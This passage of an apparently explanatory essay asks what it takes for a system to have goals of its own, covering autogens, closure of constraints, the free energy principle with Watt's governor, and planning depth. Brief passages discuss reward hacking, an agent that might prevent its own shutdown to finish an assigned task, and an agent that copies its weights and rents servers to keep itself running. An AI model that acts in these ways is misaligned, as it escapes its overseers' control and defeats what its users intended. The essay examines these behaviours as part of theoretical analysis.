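where I(memory) is the information that the system's state holds about its surroundings now, and I(prediction) is the information that the same state holds about them a moment later. A system that wastes little energy must therefore avoid storing details that are useless for prediction. This nearly reverses the popular account of dissipative adaptation, since the better-fitted system dissipates less. Even so, good prediction is not a goal, as a weather forecast shows. In an ordinary chip, the waste from other causes would also swamp the effect.

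If rattling is applied to the training process instead of the chip, it could help to explain why training settles on a network that succeeds, but it would not show which goal the network has. Each batch of examples pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and the weights may stay longer where the pushes are small. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that has learnt to run right always collects the reward, and so does one that has learnt to seek the coin, so training does little to change either of them.

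England himself has worked on finding better measures than heat. In *Machine learning outperforms thermodynamics in measuring how well a many-body system learns a drive* (2021), Zhong, Gold, England and colleagues simulated a spin glass, a collection of tiny magnets with conflicting interactions, and drove it with patterns of magnetic fields. Physicists had usually used thermodynamic quantities, such as the work absorbed, to judge whether such a system had learnt its drive. The team instead trained a neural network to compress the detailed arrangement of the magnets into a few numbers, and used those to test, for example, whether they could tell which field the magnets had experienced. This method detected learning more reliably and measured it more precisely than the thermodynamic quantities did.

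The finding makes sense because absorbed work is a single total that many different arrangements can share. In a trained network, the activations correspond to the detailed arrangement, and researchers can record them directly. But Zhong and colleagues detected a trace of past fields in the magnets, and a system can carry a trace of its past without having a goal, as mud does when it holds a footprint. If researchers found a record of the coin in a game-playing network's activations, they would still have to check whether the network uses it to choose its moves.

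## A molecular shell that rebuilds itself: goals as self-maintenance

Several philosophers and biologists think that a system has goals of its own when it must keep producing the conditions for its own existence. A bacterium dies if it can't find food, but mud still exists after rain washes out a footprint. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, develop this idea using an object simpler than any cell, which they call an autogen.

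### How the shell rebuilds itself

An autogen resembles a virus, which is a protein shell around genetic material. But an autogen has no genes and, unlike a virus, can reproduce without taking over a cell. It combines two chemical processes common in living things.

One process involves a pair of catalysts, molecules that speed up a reaction without changing themselves. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2024), in *Origins of biological teleology*, label the molecules with letters. Catalyst f turns a raw material, a, into catalyst c. Catalyst c turns another raw material, d, into catalyst f and a by-product, g. More f therefore means more c, and more c means more f. Let N be the total amount of the two catalysts in a small region, k the rate at which each makes the other, and δ the rate at which they drift away. In the simplest case,

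N′ = (k − δ)·N

If k is 3 per hour and δ is 1 per hour, N doubles about every 21 minutes. But the reaction uses up a and d, and k falls with them. Once the raw materials drop below a third of their original level, the catalysts drift away faster than they form, and the reaction dies out.

The other process is self-assembly, in which molecules of the right shape lock together like a growing crystal. Molecules of the by-product g do this and tend to form a closed shell. As the shell grows, it uses up the g around it, so growth soon stalls without a fresh supply.

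When the two processes occur together, each provides what the other lacks. The catalysts keep producing g, so shells grow fastest where the catalysts are most active, and a closing shell is likely to trap some of both catalysts. The shell stops them from drifting apart. It also cuts them off from the raw materials, so the reaction stops before the materials run out.

The result is an inert capsule. If something cracks it open where a and d are plentiful, the catalysts start working again and a new shell forms. If the contents spread out a little, they may form two capsules. If they spread too far, no shell closes in time and the autogen is permanently lost. Deacon has been developing this thought experiment since 2006, and he and García-Valdecasas believe chemists could test it with real molecules.

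### An end of its own

Deacon and García-Valdecasas call a process terminal if it runs until some quantity reaches a maximum or minimum. A ball coming to rest and a cup of tea cooling are terminal. A whirlpool in a draining bath is also terminal, although it looks organized. It helps the water drain, and so uses up the difference in water level that keeps it turning.

Each half of the autogen also comes to a stop when it runs by itself. Together they stop at a state that neither would reach alone, with both catalysts inside the shell and leftover raw materials outside. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call this state a target, and they think it is an end the system has for itself because the repair preserves the system's ability to repair itself. Unlike a thermostat, which keeps a room warm for the people in it, an autogen benefits from its own repairs.

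The contrast with the ball is less sharp than they suggest. They say a target-directed process does work against what would otherwise happen. But catalysts only speed up reactions that already run downhill in energy, and the shell assembles spontaneously, so the molecules would carry out every step of the repair if left alone. The closed capsule is an attractor, like the ball's resting place. The difference is that the shell and the catalysts depend on each other. The catalysts produce the shell and would soon disperse without it, whereas the bowl would keep its shape without the ball. The argument is stronger if it rests on this mutual dependence.

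### Closure of constraints

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio set out the general principle, closure of constraints, in 2015. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, at least over the period of interest. Blood vessels, for example, guide the flow of blood. But constraints wear out, and something has to replace them. A set of constraints has closure if every member helps to make or maintain at least one other member, and is itself made or maintained with the help of at least one other.

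In a cell, the membrane holds the enzymes together and the enzymes build the membrane. The cell still takes in food and energy, but it makes its own constraints. A whirlpool, by contrast, does nothing to maintain the plughole that shapes it.

Closure also provides a standard for what counts as an error. The other organs rely on the heart to pump blood, and the heart relies on them. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, use this mutual dependence to explain why pumping is the heart's function. A heart that pumps too weakly fails by the standard of what the body needs now, not what natural selection favoured in its ancestors. García-Valdecasas and Deacon contrast this with a molecule that merely copies itself. If a copy comes out different, an observer may call it a mistake, but nothing in the process detects or corrects it.

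Theorists disagree about how much closure is enough. Even without a shell, catalysts c and f make each other, so they satisfy the definition. García-Valdecasas and Deacon think this is too little, because the pair would still use up its raw materials and disperse. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) lists even the complete autogen as only a candidate for minimal autonomy until someone demonstrates that it regenerates its parts.

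*Bridging the Gap* (2025) treats goals as a matter of degree. According to the paper, they arise when a system acquires reliable information about its surroundings and uses it to stay viable. The paper also proposes operational markers for this kind of organization. An autogen would presumably have goals only to a slight degree, since it responds only to damage to its shell.

A more serious difficulty is that closure accounts for only one goal, staying in existence, and some behaviour works against that goal. Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so they do not swim upstream to keep themselves alive. Treating the whole line of descent as the self-maintaining system would explain the salmon, but only by choosing the system to suit the behaviour.

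### Habits that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and Rama try to explain more particular goals by applying the principle to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because repeating it makes it easier to repeat. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but think that interdependent habits can together form an identity that needs maintaining.

Goals within this web are means to other goals. In their example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. There is none in the fridge or the pantry, so the guest tries a shop and then a café. If every source failed, the guest would have to give up on ginger ale and find another way to feel at ease at the party.

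Barandiaran and Rama describe a goal as a temporary attractor that disappears once the system reaches it. They reject the idea that a goal is just an attractor, because the main goal of every living thing would then be to die. Goal-directed behaviour must start in relation to the goal and be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another route. Failure must also have consequences, such as a better attempt or a change of plan.

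Barandiaran and Rama apply these requirements to a well-known mistake that babies make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby looks in A again. But babies crawling towards A change course if someone moves the box, and after searching in the wrong place they look at the people around them, apparently because they expected to find the toy. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that the baby has the goal of getting the toy, but the habit of going to A interferes. The CoinRun agent also went to the wrong place, but it jumped against the wall indefinitely with the coin in view and gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

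A language model fixing a bug would meet most of these requirements. It starts work because of the bug, tries another repair when one fails, and stops when the tests pass. Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that the goal is its own, because designers and users assign an artefact's goals, and failing to reach them has no consequences for the machine itself. Their objection is therefore based on the model's lack of self-maintenance rather than on its behaviour.

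### Borrowed goals

López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organization to stay viable. To test for closure, they propose choosing a boundary for the system, mapping which constraints maintain which, and disabling the constraints one by one to see whether the system restores or replaces them.

They also propose a Semantic Closure Index for what they call interpreters, the parts that turn signals into effects, such as the molecular machinery that reads a cell's genes. Each interpreter i has an importance W(i), based on how much the system's viability depends on it:

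SCI = Σ W(i)·m(i)·u(i) / Σ W(i)

Here m(i) is 1 if the system itself maintains the interpreter, and u(i) is 1 if disrupting the interpreter disturbs the system's sensing and control. Otherwise, each is 0. A bacterium that maintains all its interpreters scores 1. Suppose a language-model agent relies on its trained network (importance 0.5), a chip (0.4) and a search tool (0.1). The developers trained the network and a factory made the chip, so neither counts. If the agent wrote the search tool and keeps it working, the agent scores 0.1; otherwise it scores 0. These numbers are invented, and the index still needs calibrating on real systems.

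López-Díaz and Gershenson conclude that a trained language model by itself is not autonomous, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, its power supply or the training it depends on. When a chip fails, a technician replaces it. On this theory, a goal such as "repair the program" belongs to the person who asked, not to the model. They leave open the possibility of artificial agents, since closure does not require any particular material. A language model could be part of a larger system that maintains itself, but the goals would then belong to the whole system.

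Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) also leave the possibility open in *The Problem of Meaning*, where they ask how to build a machine whose goals and values originate in the machine itself. It would have to consist of processes that keep one another going and would otherwise break down, and it would avoid situations that threaten them. Engineers have struggled to build machines that physically produce themselves, so Kiverstein and colleagues consider robots whose patterns of perception and movement sustain one another, like the habits that Barandiaran and Rama describe.

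If that is enough, a robot could have its own goals even though a factory built its body. A language model with fixed weights would still have trouble qualifying, because repeating an action does not strengthen the habit, except through what it saves in memory.

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) sets a stricter condition, which is that an agent's thermodynamics must directly implement its thinking. Kiefer argues that in living things, random physical fluctuations help to produce beliefs and actions. Digital chips work by suppressing such fluctuations, so that a slightly high or low voltage still counts as the same 1 or 0. Kiefer compares a digital system to a sign made of flaming letters. The message depends on the shape of the letters, and anything else that glowed would convey it just as well. Giving the computer a physical source of random numbers would be only a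 first step toward meeting the condition, because in a living agent the fluctuations run through the whole system.

Kiefer sees reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, as a symptom of lacking real motivation. For example, a cleaning robot might switch off its camera so that it registers no mess. People do something similar when they take addictive drugs, but Kiefer thinks a pure reinforcement-learning agent, unlike a person, would have no reason to do anything else. The CoinRun agent is a counterexample. It ran past the coin, the only thing that had earned it a reward, so it was not pursuing reward.

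Kiefer's condition is also hard to justify as a requirement for having goals. Cells suppress some noise too, for instance by correcting DNA copying errors. A chip that computed with thermal fluctuations could still depend on technicians for every repair, so it could meet Kiefer's condition without having closure.

### What follows if the goals are borrowed

A trained network could lack goals of its own and still cause harm, just as a homing torpedo can sink a ship even though it doesn't build or repair itself. Safety researchers want to know which outcomes a system will bring about and what it will do if something gets in its way. Testing for closure doesn't help them predict either, because a trained network, the same network with random weights and a pocket calculator all lack closure. For example, the result can't help them predict whether a model will repair a program or rewrite the program's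 tests.

Calling a network's goals "borrowed" can also be misleading. The CoinRun agent did not maintain itself, so by this theory its goal of moving right was not its own. But it didn't borrow that goal from its designers either, because they wanted it to get the coin. A network can therefore steer towards an outcome that neither helps it survive nor matches what anyone wanted.

An agent could protect itself without having closure. If someone tells it to keep a website running for a year, being switched off in March would make it fail, so it would have a reason to prevent the shutdown even though the goal came from somebody else.

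### An agent that copies itself or pays its way

Suppose an agent copies its weights to another server. García-Valdecasas and Deacon deny that copying alone creates norms, because a simple replicator can't correct its errors. The agent could correct errors by comparing each copy with the original and repairing any differences, but it would still need a server that other people had built, much as a virus needs a cell. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a factory can build robots without being autonomous, whereas an organism passes on the organization that lets its offspring maintain themselves. An agent that copies only its weights is more like the factory, because it doesn't pass on that organization.

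Now suppose the agent also earns money and rents the servers it runs on. It then continues to exist only because of what it does, and a few bad months could end it. It still depends on chips it doesn't make. Closure allows a system to take in materials and energy, but a chip is a constraint, since it channels electric current without being used up. But relying on some outside constraints can't be enough to rule out having goals of one's own. A person with a pacemaker also relies on a constraint made in a factory, and nobody concludes that this person has no goals of their own.

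The test of disabling parts would probably give a mixed result. If someone shut down one server and the remaining copies rented another and restored the lost copy, that would be evidence of closure. The chips would count against closure unless paying a manufacturer counts as maintaining them, which depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system includes the manufacturers, it comes closer to maintaining itself, but its goals then belong to a group that includes many people. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that closure is always relative to a chosen boundary and recommend repeating the test with several boundaries.

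Paying for its own servers would therefore bring an agent closer to having its own goals, but would not prove that it had them. The practical effect could be larger, because if the copies varied, only those that kept paying would survive, whatever their original instructions. After a while, most of the remaining agents would be good at keeping themselves running. To find out what else they were trying to achieve, researchers would still have to change the agents' surroundings and see what they did.

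## A steam-engine governor: the free energy principle

An autogen would last because it repairs itself. The free energy principle starts from the broader fact that some things last. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who has developed the principle since 2006, argues that anything that keeps its form and stays distinct from its surroundings can be described as if it held beliefs about them and acted on those beliefs. If he is right, anything that persists has something like a purpose. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) recounts how the idea began as a theory of the brain and became, from 2013, a claim about self-organizing systems of any type and scale.

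James Watt's steam-engine governor is a good test case because nobody disputes how it works. A steam engine tends to speed up when its load is light and slow down when the load is heavy. The governor counters this with two metal balls on hinged arms, which hang from a spindle that the engine turns. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the arms sink and the valve opens again, until the engine settles at a steady speed. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor as an example of control without representation. A computer doing the same job would begin by measuring the flywheel's speed, but the governor has no symbols that stand for anything, as *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains.

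### Surprisal and free energy

Imagine a watcher who can see the governor's arms but not the engine. Suppose that over a long period the four combinations occur with these probabilities:

| | Arms high | Arms low |
|---|---|---|
| Engine fast | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Engine normal | 0.08 | 0.72 |

The surprisal of an observation b is −ln p(b), so rare observations have a high surprisal. The arms are high 26% of the time, which gives a surprisal of 1.35, and low 74% of the time, which gives 0.30. When they are high, the probability that the engine is fast is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. That is the belief a perfect reasoner would hold. Let q be the belief that the watcher actually holds. The variational free energy is

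F = −ln p(b) + Σ q(y)·ln [q(y) / p(y | b)]

where y runs over the hidden states, here "fast" and "normal". The sum measures the gap between the watcher's belief and the correct one. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, so F is never lower than the surprisal. A watcher who sees high arms but still gives a fast engine its usual 20% has a gap of 0.52 and an F of 1.86. Raising the 20% to 50% brings F down to 1.43, and at 69% it reaches 1.35, the surprisal itself.

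Statisticians use F because they can calculate it without knowing the surprisal. The formula rearranges to Σ q(y)·ln [q(y) / p(y, b)], which uses only q and the entries in the table. For the first watcher it gives 0.2·ln(0.2/0.18) + 0.8·ln(0.8/0.08) = 1.86, as before. Calculating the surprisal directly means adding up p(y, b) over every hidden state. This is easy with two states, but a real environment has far too many for it to be feasible. Statisticians can still calculate F in that case if they choose a simple enough q.

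A better belief can only close the gap, which lowers F to 1.35 at best. To lower it further, the watcher has to change the observation, for instance by partly closing the valve until the arms drop, after which F can fall as far as 0.30. Lowering F through both belief and action is called active inference. The table determines the goal, since the watcher has reason to lower the arms only because the model makes low arms probable. This also explains why an animal that avoids surprise need not spend its life in a dark room. If its model assigns a high probability to being well fed, the hunger it would soon feel there has a high surprisal.

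### Inside, outside and the blanket

So far a person has supplied the model, but Friston makes the more ambitious claim that a physical system supplies its own. He divides the variables that describe the world into four kinds: the internal states of the system, the external states of its surroundings, and the sensory and active states between them. External states affect internal states only through the sensory states, and internal states affect external states only through the active ones. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) uses the example of a bacterium, with the cell's surface as the sensory states and the filaments beneath it as the active states.

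The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket if, once we know them, the inside and the outside are statistically independent:

p(external, internal | blanket) = p(external | blanket) · p(internal | blanket)

If two offices communicate only through a noticeboard that keeps every message, someone who has read the whole board learns nothing more about one office by looking into the other.

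The argument also assumes a steady state, meaning that in the long run each state x has a fixed probability p(x). One part of the system's average motion then reduces surprisal by moving towards more probable states, while the other part circulates among equally probable states. The circulating part breaks detailed balance, so the principle can cover living things.

Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and a range of probable external states. Pairing the two lets us treat each average internal state as a belief about the outside. Friston and colleagues argue that, on average, the internal and active states move roughly downhill in F, so the system looks as if it were revising its beliefs and acting on them. They call this a principle of least action for the system's most likely path.

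They also treat the long-run probabilities as encoding the system's goal states. This raises a problem that also arose in the word game. Surprisal, like the fitted potential, is high for any state a system rarely occupies, so the theory classifies a goal that an agent keeps missing as a state the agent avoids.

### Rewriting the governor

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, turned the governor into an active-inference agent. They began with the ordinary mechanics. Let ψ be the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω the speed of the flywheel. Then

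ψ″ = (nω)²·sin ψ·cos ψ − (g/l)·sin ψ − (c/m)·ψ′

I·ω′ = k·cos ψ − G

Here n is the gear ratio between flywheel and spindle, g the strength of gravity, l the length of the arms, m the mass of a ball, c the friction, I the flywheel's resistance to changes of speed and G the drag of the load. The constant k relates the height of the balls to the engine's turning force. At a steady speed nothing changes, which requires

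cos ψ₀ = G/k and (nω₀)² = g/(l·cos ψ₀)

With arms 30 centimetres long and a load equal to half of k, the arms settle at 60 degrees and the spindle turns 77 times a minute. If the load grows by 20%, they settle at 53 degrees and 70 turns a minute. The governor therefore reduces changes of speed without abolishing them, because the valve can stay further open only if the arms hang lower, and they hang lower only if the spindle turns more slowly. Close to the steady state, the engine's speed obeys

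ω′ = −sin ψ₀·(k/I)·(ψ − ψ₀)

Baltieri and colleagues then wrote down a model of the engine "from the perspective of a governor". The observation is the arm angle ψ, which equals a hidden state x plus noise. The hidden state returns to ψ₀ at a rate α, with some noise of its own. If μ is the agent's estimate of x, the free energy is, apart from constants,

F = ½·[π·(ψ − μ)² + ρ·(μ′ + α·(μ − ψ₀))²]

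where π and ρ say how precise the observation and the model are. They made α very large, which pins the estimate μ to ψ₀. All that remains is for action to reduce the difference between ψ and ψ₀, and lowering F gives

a′ = −(effect of a on ψ)·π·(ψ − ψ₀)

Finally, they set π equal to k/I and the effect of action on the angle equal to sin ψ₀. The result has the same form as the mechanical equation for the engine's speed.

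Since the equation is the same, the rewriting makes no new prediction about the speed. It also gives the parts some odd roles. Setting π to k/I means that a heavier flywheel counts as a noisier sensor, although its weight adds no noise to any measurement. The agent's estimate of the angle stays at ψ₀ wherever the arms are, so no evidence can change it. Baltieri and colleagues also point out in a note that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment.

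The mechanics contain something that the rewritten equation leaves out. Working through the full equations for a small disturbance shows that the engine settles only if

c/m > 2G/(I·ω₀)

If the joints have too little friction, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the engine's speed swings more and more widely, much like the torpedo that steers by out-of-date sound. The rewritten equation leaves out friction, and Baltieri and colleagues assume that the governor meets the usual conditions for stability.

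Mechanics is also the better guide to what the governor's goal would be, if it has one. The goal could be a certain engine speed or a certain arm angle. An engineer could test which by changing the gears so that the spindle turns twice as fast for the same engine speed. According to the equations, the arms would settle at the old angle and the engine at half its old speed, which suggests that the goal is the angle. But a heavier load changes the angle too. The free-energy version accounts for this by making ψ₀ depend on the load, so the agent "prefers" whatever angle the arms will settle at. The governor therefore counts as reaching its goal exactly even when the engine runs 9% slow under a heavy load, which the engine's owner would call a partial failure.

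Baltieri and colleagues meant the exercise as a warning. They think that searching for the model inside the governor would be a "category mistake", because the noise terms and the very large α describe an observer's assumptions, not parts of the machine. They still value active inference as a mathematical language that connects control theory, statistics and biology. The forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* is more critical, arguing that a thermostat is easier to understand as a feedback system than as something that predicts a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true.

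In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) distinguish being a model from having one. An observer can treat the governor as a model of its engine, because the angle of its arms varies with the engine's speed. A brain that generates predictions and uses their errors to correct them is better described as having a model. They suggest we are justified in saying that a system has a model if that hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. The governor fails that test, since we can already predict everything it does from its mechanics.

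### The counterexamples

One could object that the governor is a bad example because Baltieri and colleagues built its model by hand, while the free energy principle is supposed to show that anything with a Markov blanket gets such a description automatically. Researchers have had a long technical dispute over whether the principle shows this.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021) examined Friston's 2013 argument and found that the literature treated two definitions of a blanket as the same. One requires that the inside and outside do not influence each other directly. The other is the statistical independence defined above. One of their counterexamples has four variables, one of each kind, with no direct influence between inside and outside. Yet if we fix the sensory and active variables, the other two still have a correlation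 of about 0.15, whereas the second definition requires it to be zero. The correlation remains because the blanket's present state does not record its past, and the outside may have affected the inside earlier through a sensory state that has since changed.

The original idea of a Markov blanket avoided this problem because it came from networks without loops. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) notes that in such networks, a simple rule applied to the connections is enough to find the blanket. But a system that acts on its surroundings and senses the result forms a loop with them.

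Biehl and colleagues then showed that the argument fails even when the system has both kinds of blanket. Friston's central lemma was that there is always a belief q, depending only on the internal states, for which the system moves downhill in F. They constructed systems for which no such q exists. They also found cases in which q exists but can be arbitrarily far from the correct belief, so the internal states cannot be said to have correctly inferred the external ones.

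Friston and colleagues replied to an earlier draft that some of these observations were correct but that none of them confounded the principle. They said the principle applies only if the blanket arises from sparse wiring and certain circulating flows are absent, and conceded that early versions had not made this explicit. They also argued that the size of the gap between q and the correct belief does not matter. If the gap is 5 everywhere, F is the surprisal plus 5 and has the same slope. They admitted that nothing guarantees a constant gap, which is why they describe the system as only "approximating" approximate inference.

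Friston and colleagues also relied on a change made in Friston's later papers, which they said the draft had overlooked. In those papers, the belief depends on the average or most probable internal state for a given state of the blanket, rather than on the internal state at a given moment. This avoids the counterexamples but raises another problem. As Biehl and colleagues pointed out in their published version, anyone who knows the state of the blanket can work out that average, so it cannot contain more information about the outside than the blanket does. It is then unclear why we should attribute the belief to the inside of the system. In a governor, we would be attributing to the linkage a belief that we could read off the arms.

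### How many systems qualify?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the conditions hold. They studied the simplest systems that could meet them, in which each variable affects the others weakly and in proportion to its own value, with random noise added. These systems had both a blanket and no circulation between the four kinds of state, as required, only in a very narrow range of parameters. In particular, different kinds of state had to influence each other equally strongly, which is rarely true in living things. For example, a food molecule that binds to a bacterium's receptor changes how the cell swims, but the receptor hardly affects the supply of food.

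They also objected to the words "on average". Consider two variables that obey

y′ = −y + 2b and b′ = −y − b

with equal noise added to both. Left alone, the pair spirals in towards zero. When b is 1, however, y has an average value of 0.2 and an average rate of change of −0.2 + 2 = 1.8, which points away from zero. Aguilera and colleagues give an example of this kind to show that the average flow for a given blanket state can point the opposite way from where the system is going. They compare the principle to the statement that organisms in some environment maximize their fitness on average, which tells us very little about what one of them will do next.

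Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted these results. They blamed an unfortunate choice of notation for making the average rate of change look the same as the rate of change of the average. But they denied that the results undermine the principle, since it leaves open whether systems really minimize free energy or can merely be described that way. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it gives up any claim to have found a criterion for goals, because such a description shows only that a system behaves as if it had them.

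Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out when sparse wiring produces a blanket. They agreed with Aguilera and colleagues that in general it need not, but they expect it to in large systems where each part interacts with only a few others. There is a blanket when certain sums of products are zero. Each sum multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry, so it is zero if no position has a non-zero number in both lists. If each list has 10 non-zero entries placed at random, the chance of this is about one in three for lists of 100 entries, about 90% for 1,000 and about 99% for 10,000. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that their result depends on whether interactions in real systems are as local as they assume.

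*On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) draws a bolder conclusion, that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets" and that blankets are rare only in small systems. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, explains that these may be soft blankets, which leak a little. A "blanket index" measures the leakage, and it is zero for a perfect blanket and tends towards zero as systems grow.

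This creates a dilemma for the principle as an account of goals. If it requires the strict conditions, it may exclude the bacterium, though this is uncertain because Aguilera and colleagues studied only weakly coupled linear systems, and a bacterium is neither weakly coupled nor linear. If soft blankets are enough, the principle applies to nearly everything, including a block of granite. Each grain pushes only on its neighbours, so the outer layer separates the inner grains from the world. The blanket index does not obviously help, since sealed rock might well leak less than a cell that takes in food and expels waste.

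Ramstead would not regard the broad reading as a defect, because on his account the principle defines what it is to be a thing, and that includes a block of granite. His position is coherent, but it means goal-directedness has to come from some further feature that only some things have. One candidate is a model of the consequences of different actions, which an agent could use to plan.

### Surprisal in a language model

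Pre-training literally lowers surprisal. If a language model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.25, its error on that token is −ln 0.25, or 1.39, which is the token's surprisal under the model. But the training process can't alter the documents to make them easier to predict, so it has only the half of active inference that updates beliefs. The trained model doesn't usually work to make its inputs predictable either. When it starts to fix a bug, it may predict with 90% confidence that its first attempt will fail the tests and still do its best to make them pass.

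To describe this agent as avoiding surprise, we have to give it a second model, in which passing the tests is probable because it is desirable. We can build one from any utility function U by making the probability of each outcome proportional to exp(U). The surprisal of an outcome is then −U plus a constant. With a utility of 2 for passing and 0 for failing, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the surprisals are 0.13 and 2.13. The outcome with the most utility always has the least surprisal, so this model has the same weakness as a utility function chosen to fit the agent's behavior. We could give the agent a model that makes a working program probable or one that makes passed tests probable, so its goal is as uncertain as before.

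In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) study simplified models of brain circuits in which the activity of the cells and the changes in their connections both lower the value of a single function. A delayed signal adjusts how the connections change, so that later results can affect what the network learns from earlier choices. They prove that the function has the same form as the variational free energy of an agent that infers hidden states and chooses actions to reduce future risk. In simulations, such networks learnt to find their way through mazes.

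The theorem is more restrictive than the general principle, because it applies only to networks whose activity and learning reduce the same cost function. For these networks, it translates the cost function into beliefs and preferences, which could help researchers identify a network's implicit assumptions. It does not test whether a network has a goal, since it applies to every network in this class regardless. A language model in ordinary use is outside the class because its weights are fixed and it calculates each token in a single pass through its layers, without its activations reducing a cost function step by step.

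### Where is a language model's blanket?

For a language model, a natural choice is to count the input text as the sensory states, the output text as the active states and the activations as the internal states. This gives a perfect Markov blanket. With the weights fixed, the text so far determines the activations, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines, so once we know the text, we can't learn more about the activations from the outside world. The same is true of an untrained network, and of a pocket calculator whose sensory states are the full record of keys pressed.

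The objection by Biehl and colleagues applies most directly here. Given the weights, the activations contain no information about the program being repaired that was not already in the text. What the model learnt in training is in the weights, which stay the same throughout the run. In the theory's terms, the weights are part of the laws by which the internal states change, not internal states. So the theory's "beliefs" leave out most of what we would ordinarily say the model knows.

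There are many other blankets to choose from. In a simple network where each layer feeds only the next, any layer between the first and last separates the layers before it from those after it, so a network of 80 layers has 78 blankets of this kind. Other blankets surround the chip, or the model together with its scaffolding, memory and tools. None of them separates the network from the Assistant character, because both depend on the same activations, so looking for a blanket can't settle whether a goal belongs to the network or to the character.

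The steady-state requirement is also a problem, because a model that fixes a bug and stops has no long-run pattern to return to except being stopped. Ramstead notes that the steady-state version is only one of several, and versions based on paths may suit such an agent better. We would still need a way to choose among the Markov blankets.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025), by Beck and Ramstead, presents an algorithm that picks out blankets from data about how a system's parts move. If each part can belong to an object, its boundary or the surroundings, 20 parts allow about 3.5 billion arrangements, and moving boundaries add more possibilities. To narrow the search, the algorithm assumes that a few hidden variables drive all the parts, that these variables have a blanket structure, and that each part follows only one of them at a time. A part may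 change its role, but it cannot pass from the inside to the outside without first joining the boundary. The algorithm then sorts the objects it finds into types by the statistics and movement of their blankets.

Researchers might use a method like this to look for groups of nodes in a network that work as a unit, which would be sensible places to look for goals. But the method also picks out objects that aren't agents, such as a travelling wave, which has a moving Markov blanket.

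## An agent in a T-shaped maze: planning depth as the test of agency

If the free energy principle applies to granite as readily as to bacteria, its defenders need another way to identify agents, and they use planning. They count a system as an agent only if its model includes the future effects of actions it could take, much as Mayr distinguished a lioness's hunt from a stone's fall. They accept that a cooling cup of tea, and even evolution by natural selection, can be described as minimizing free energy, but nothing in the tea represents what would happen if it did something else.

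Temporal depth is how far into the future such a model predicts. Someone who lets the tea cool for ten minutes shows a little of it, by comparing a burnt tongue now with a pleasant drink later. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) calls behaviour reactive if it only responds to stimuli, sentient if it depends on predicting what the system would sense after each action, and intentional if the system works backwards from an intended end state. By these definitions, a thermostat only reacts, while insects might be sentient and mammals might act intentionally.

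Using planning depth as the test of agency draws the line in an awkward place. *E. coli* considers no alternatives, so it seems to belong with the thermostat, whereas a chess program that searches ten moves ahead has plenty of depth. Defenders can reply that the bacterium has a simpler form of goal-directedness, but then the test detects only one sophisticated way of having goals.

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) gives the idea a formal basis. A "particle" here is anything with a Markov blanket, and a strange particle is one whose active states do not directly affect its internal states. It learns what it has done only from what it senses afterwards, like someone feeling for a light switch in the dark. Its beliefs must therefore include its own actions as hidden causes of what it senses. A language model is arguably wired this way, because each word it writes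 returns to it only as part of its next input. But so is an untrained network with the same architecture, so the difference between them must lie in what they predict about their actions.

### Checking the cue

Expected free energy scores a plan before the agent carries it out. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it for a single future step as

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[D(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

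where π is the plan, o an observation that might follow, x the hidden state of the world, and E an average over what the agent predicts. The probability p̃(o) is high for observations the agent prefers, so the first part is low when the plan probably leads to them. D measures how far an observation would shift the agent's beliefs about x, so the second part lowers the score of plans that bring information. The agent favours the plan with the lowest G.

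One can also split G into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the hidden state.

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston and Axel Constant, apply this to a simple maze. One arm of a T holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The agent can enter either arm or go down to a cue that reveals where the cheese is. It can't leave an arm once it has entered, so it will keep getting whichever outcome it finds there.

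In a worked example, cheese has a utility of 2, a shock −2 and the cue's signal 0. Each outcome's preferred probability is proportional to exp(utility), and we omit the constant that this adds to every score. An agent that looks one step ahead expects an average utility of 0 from an arm, so the arm's G is 0. The cue also has a utility of 0, but it reveals which of two equally likely possibilities is true, and this one bit of information lowers G by ln 2 = 0.69. The cue's G is therefore −0.69, so the agent checks the cue.

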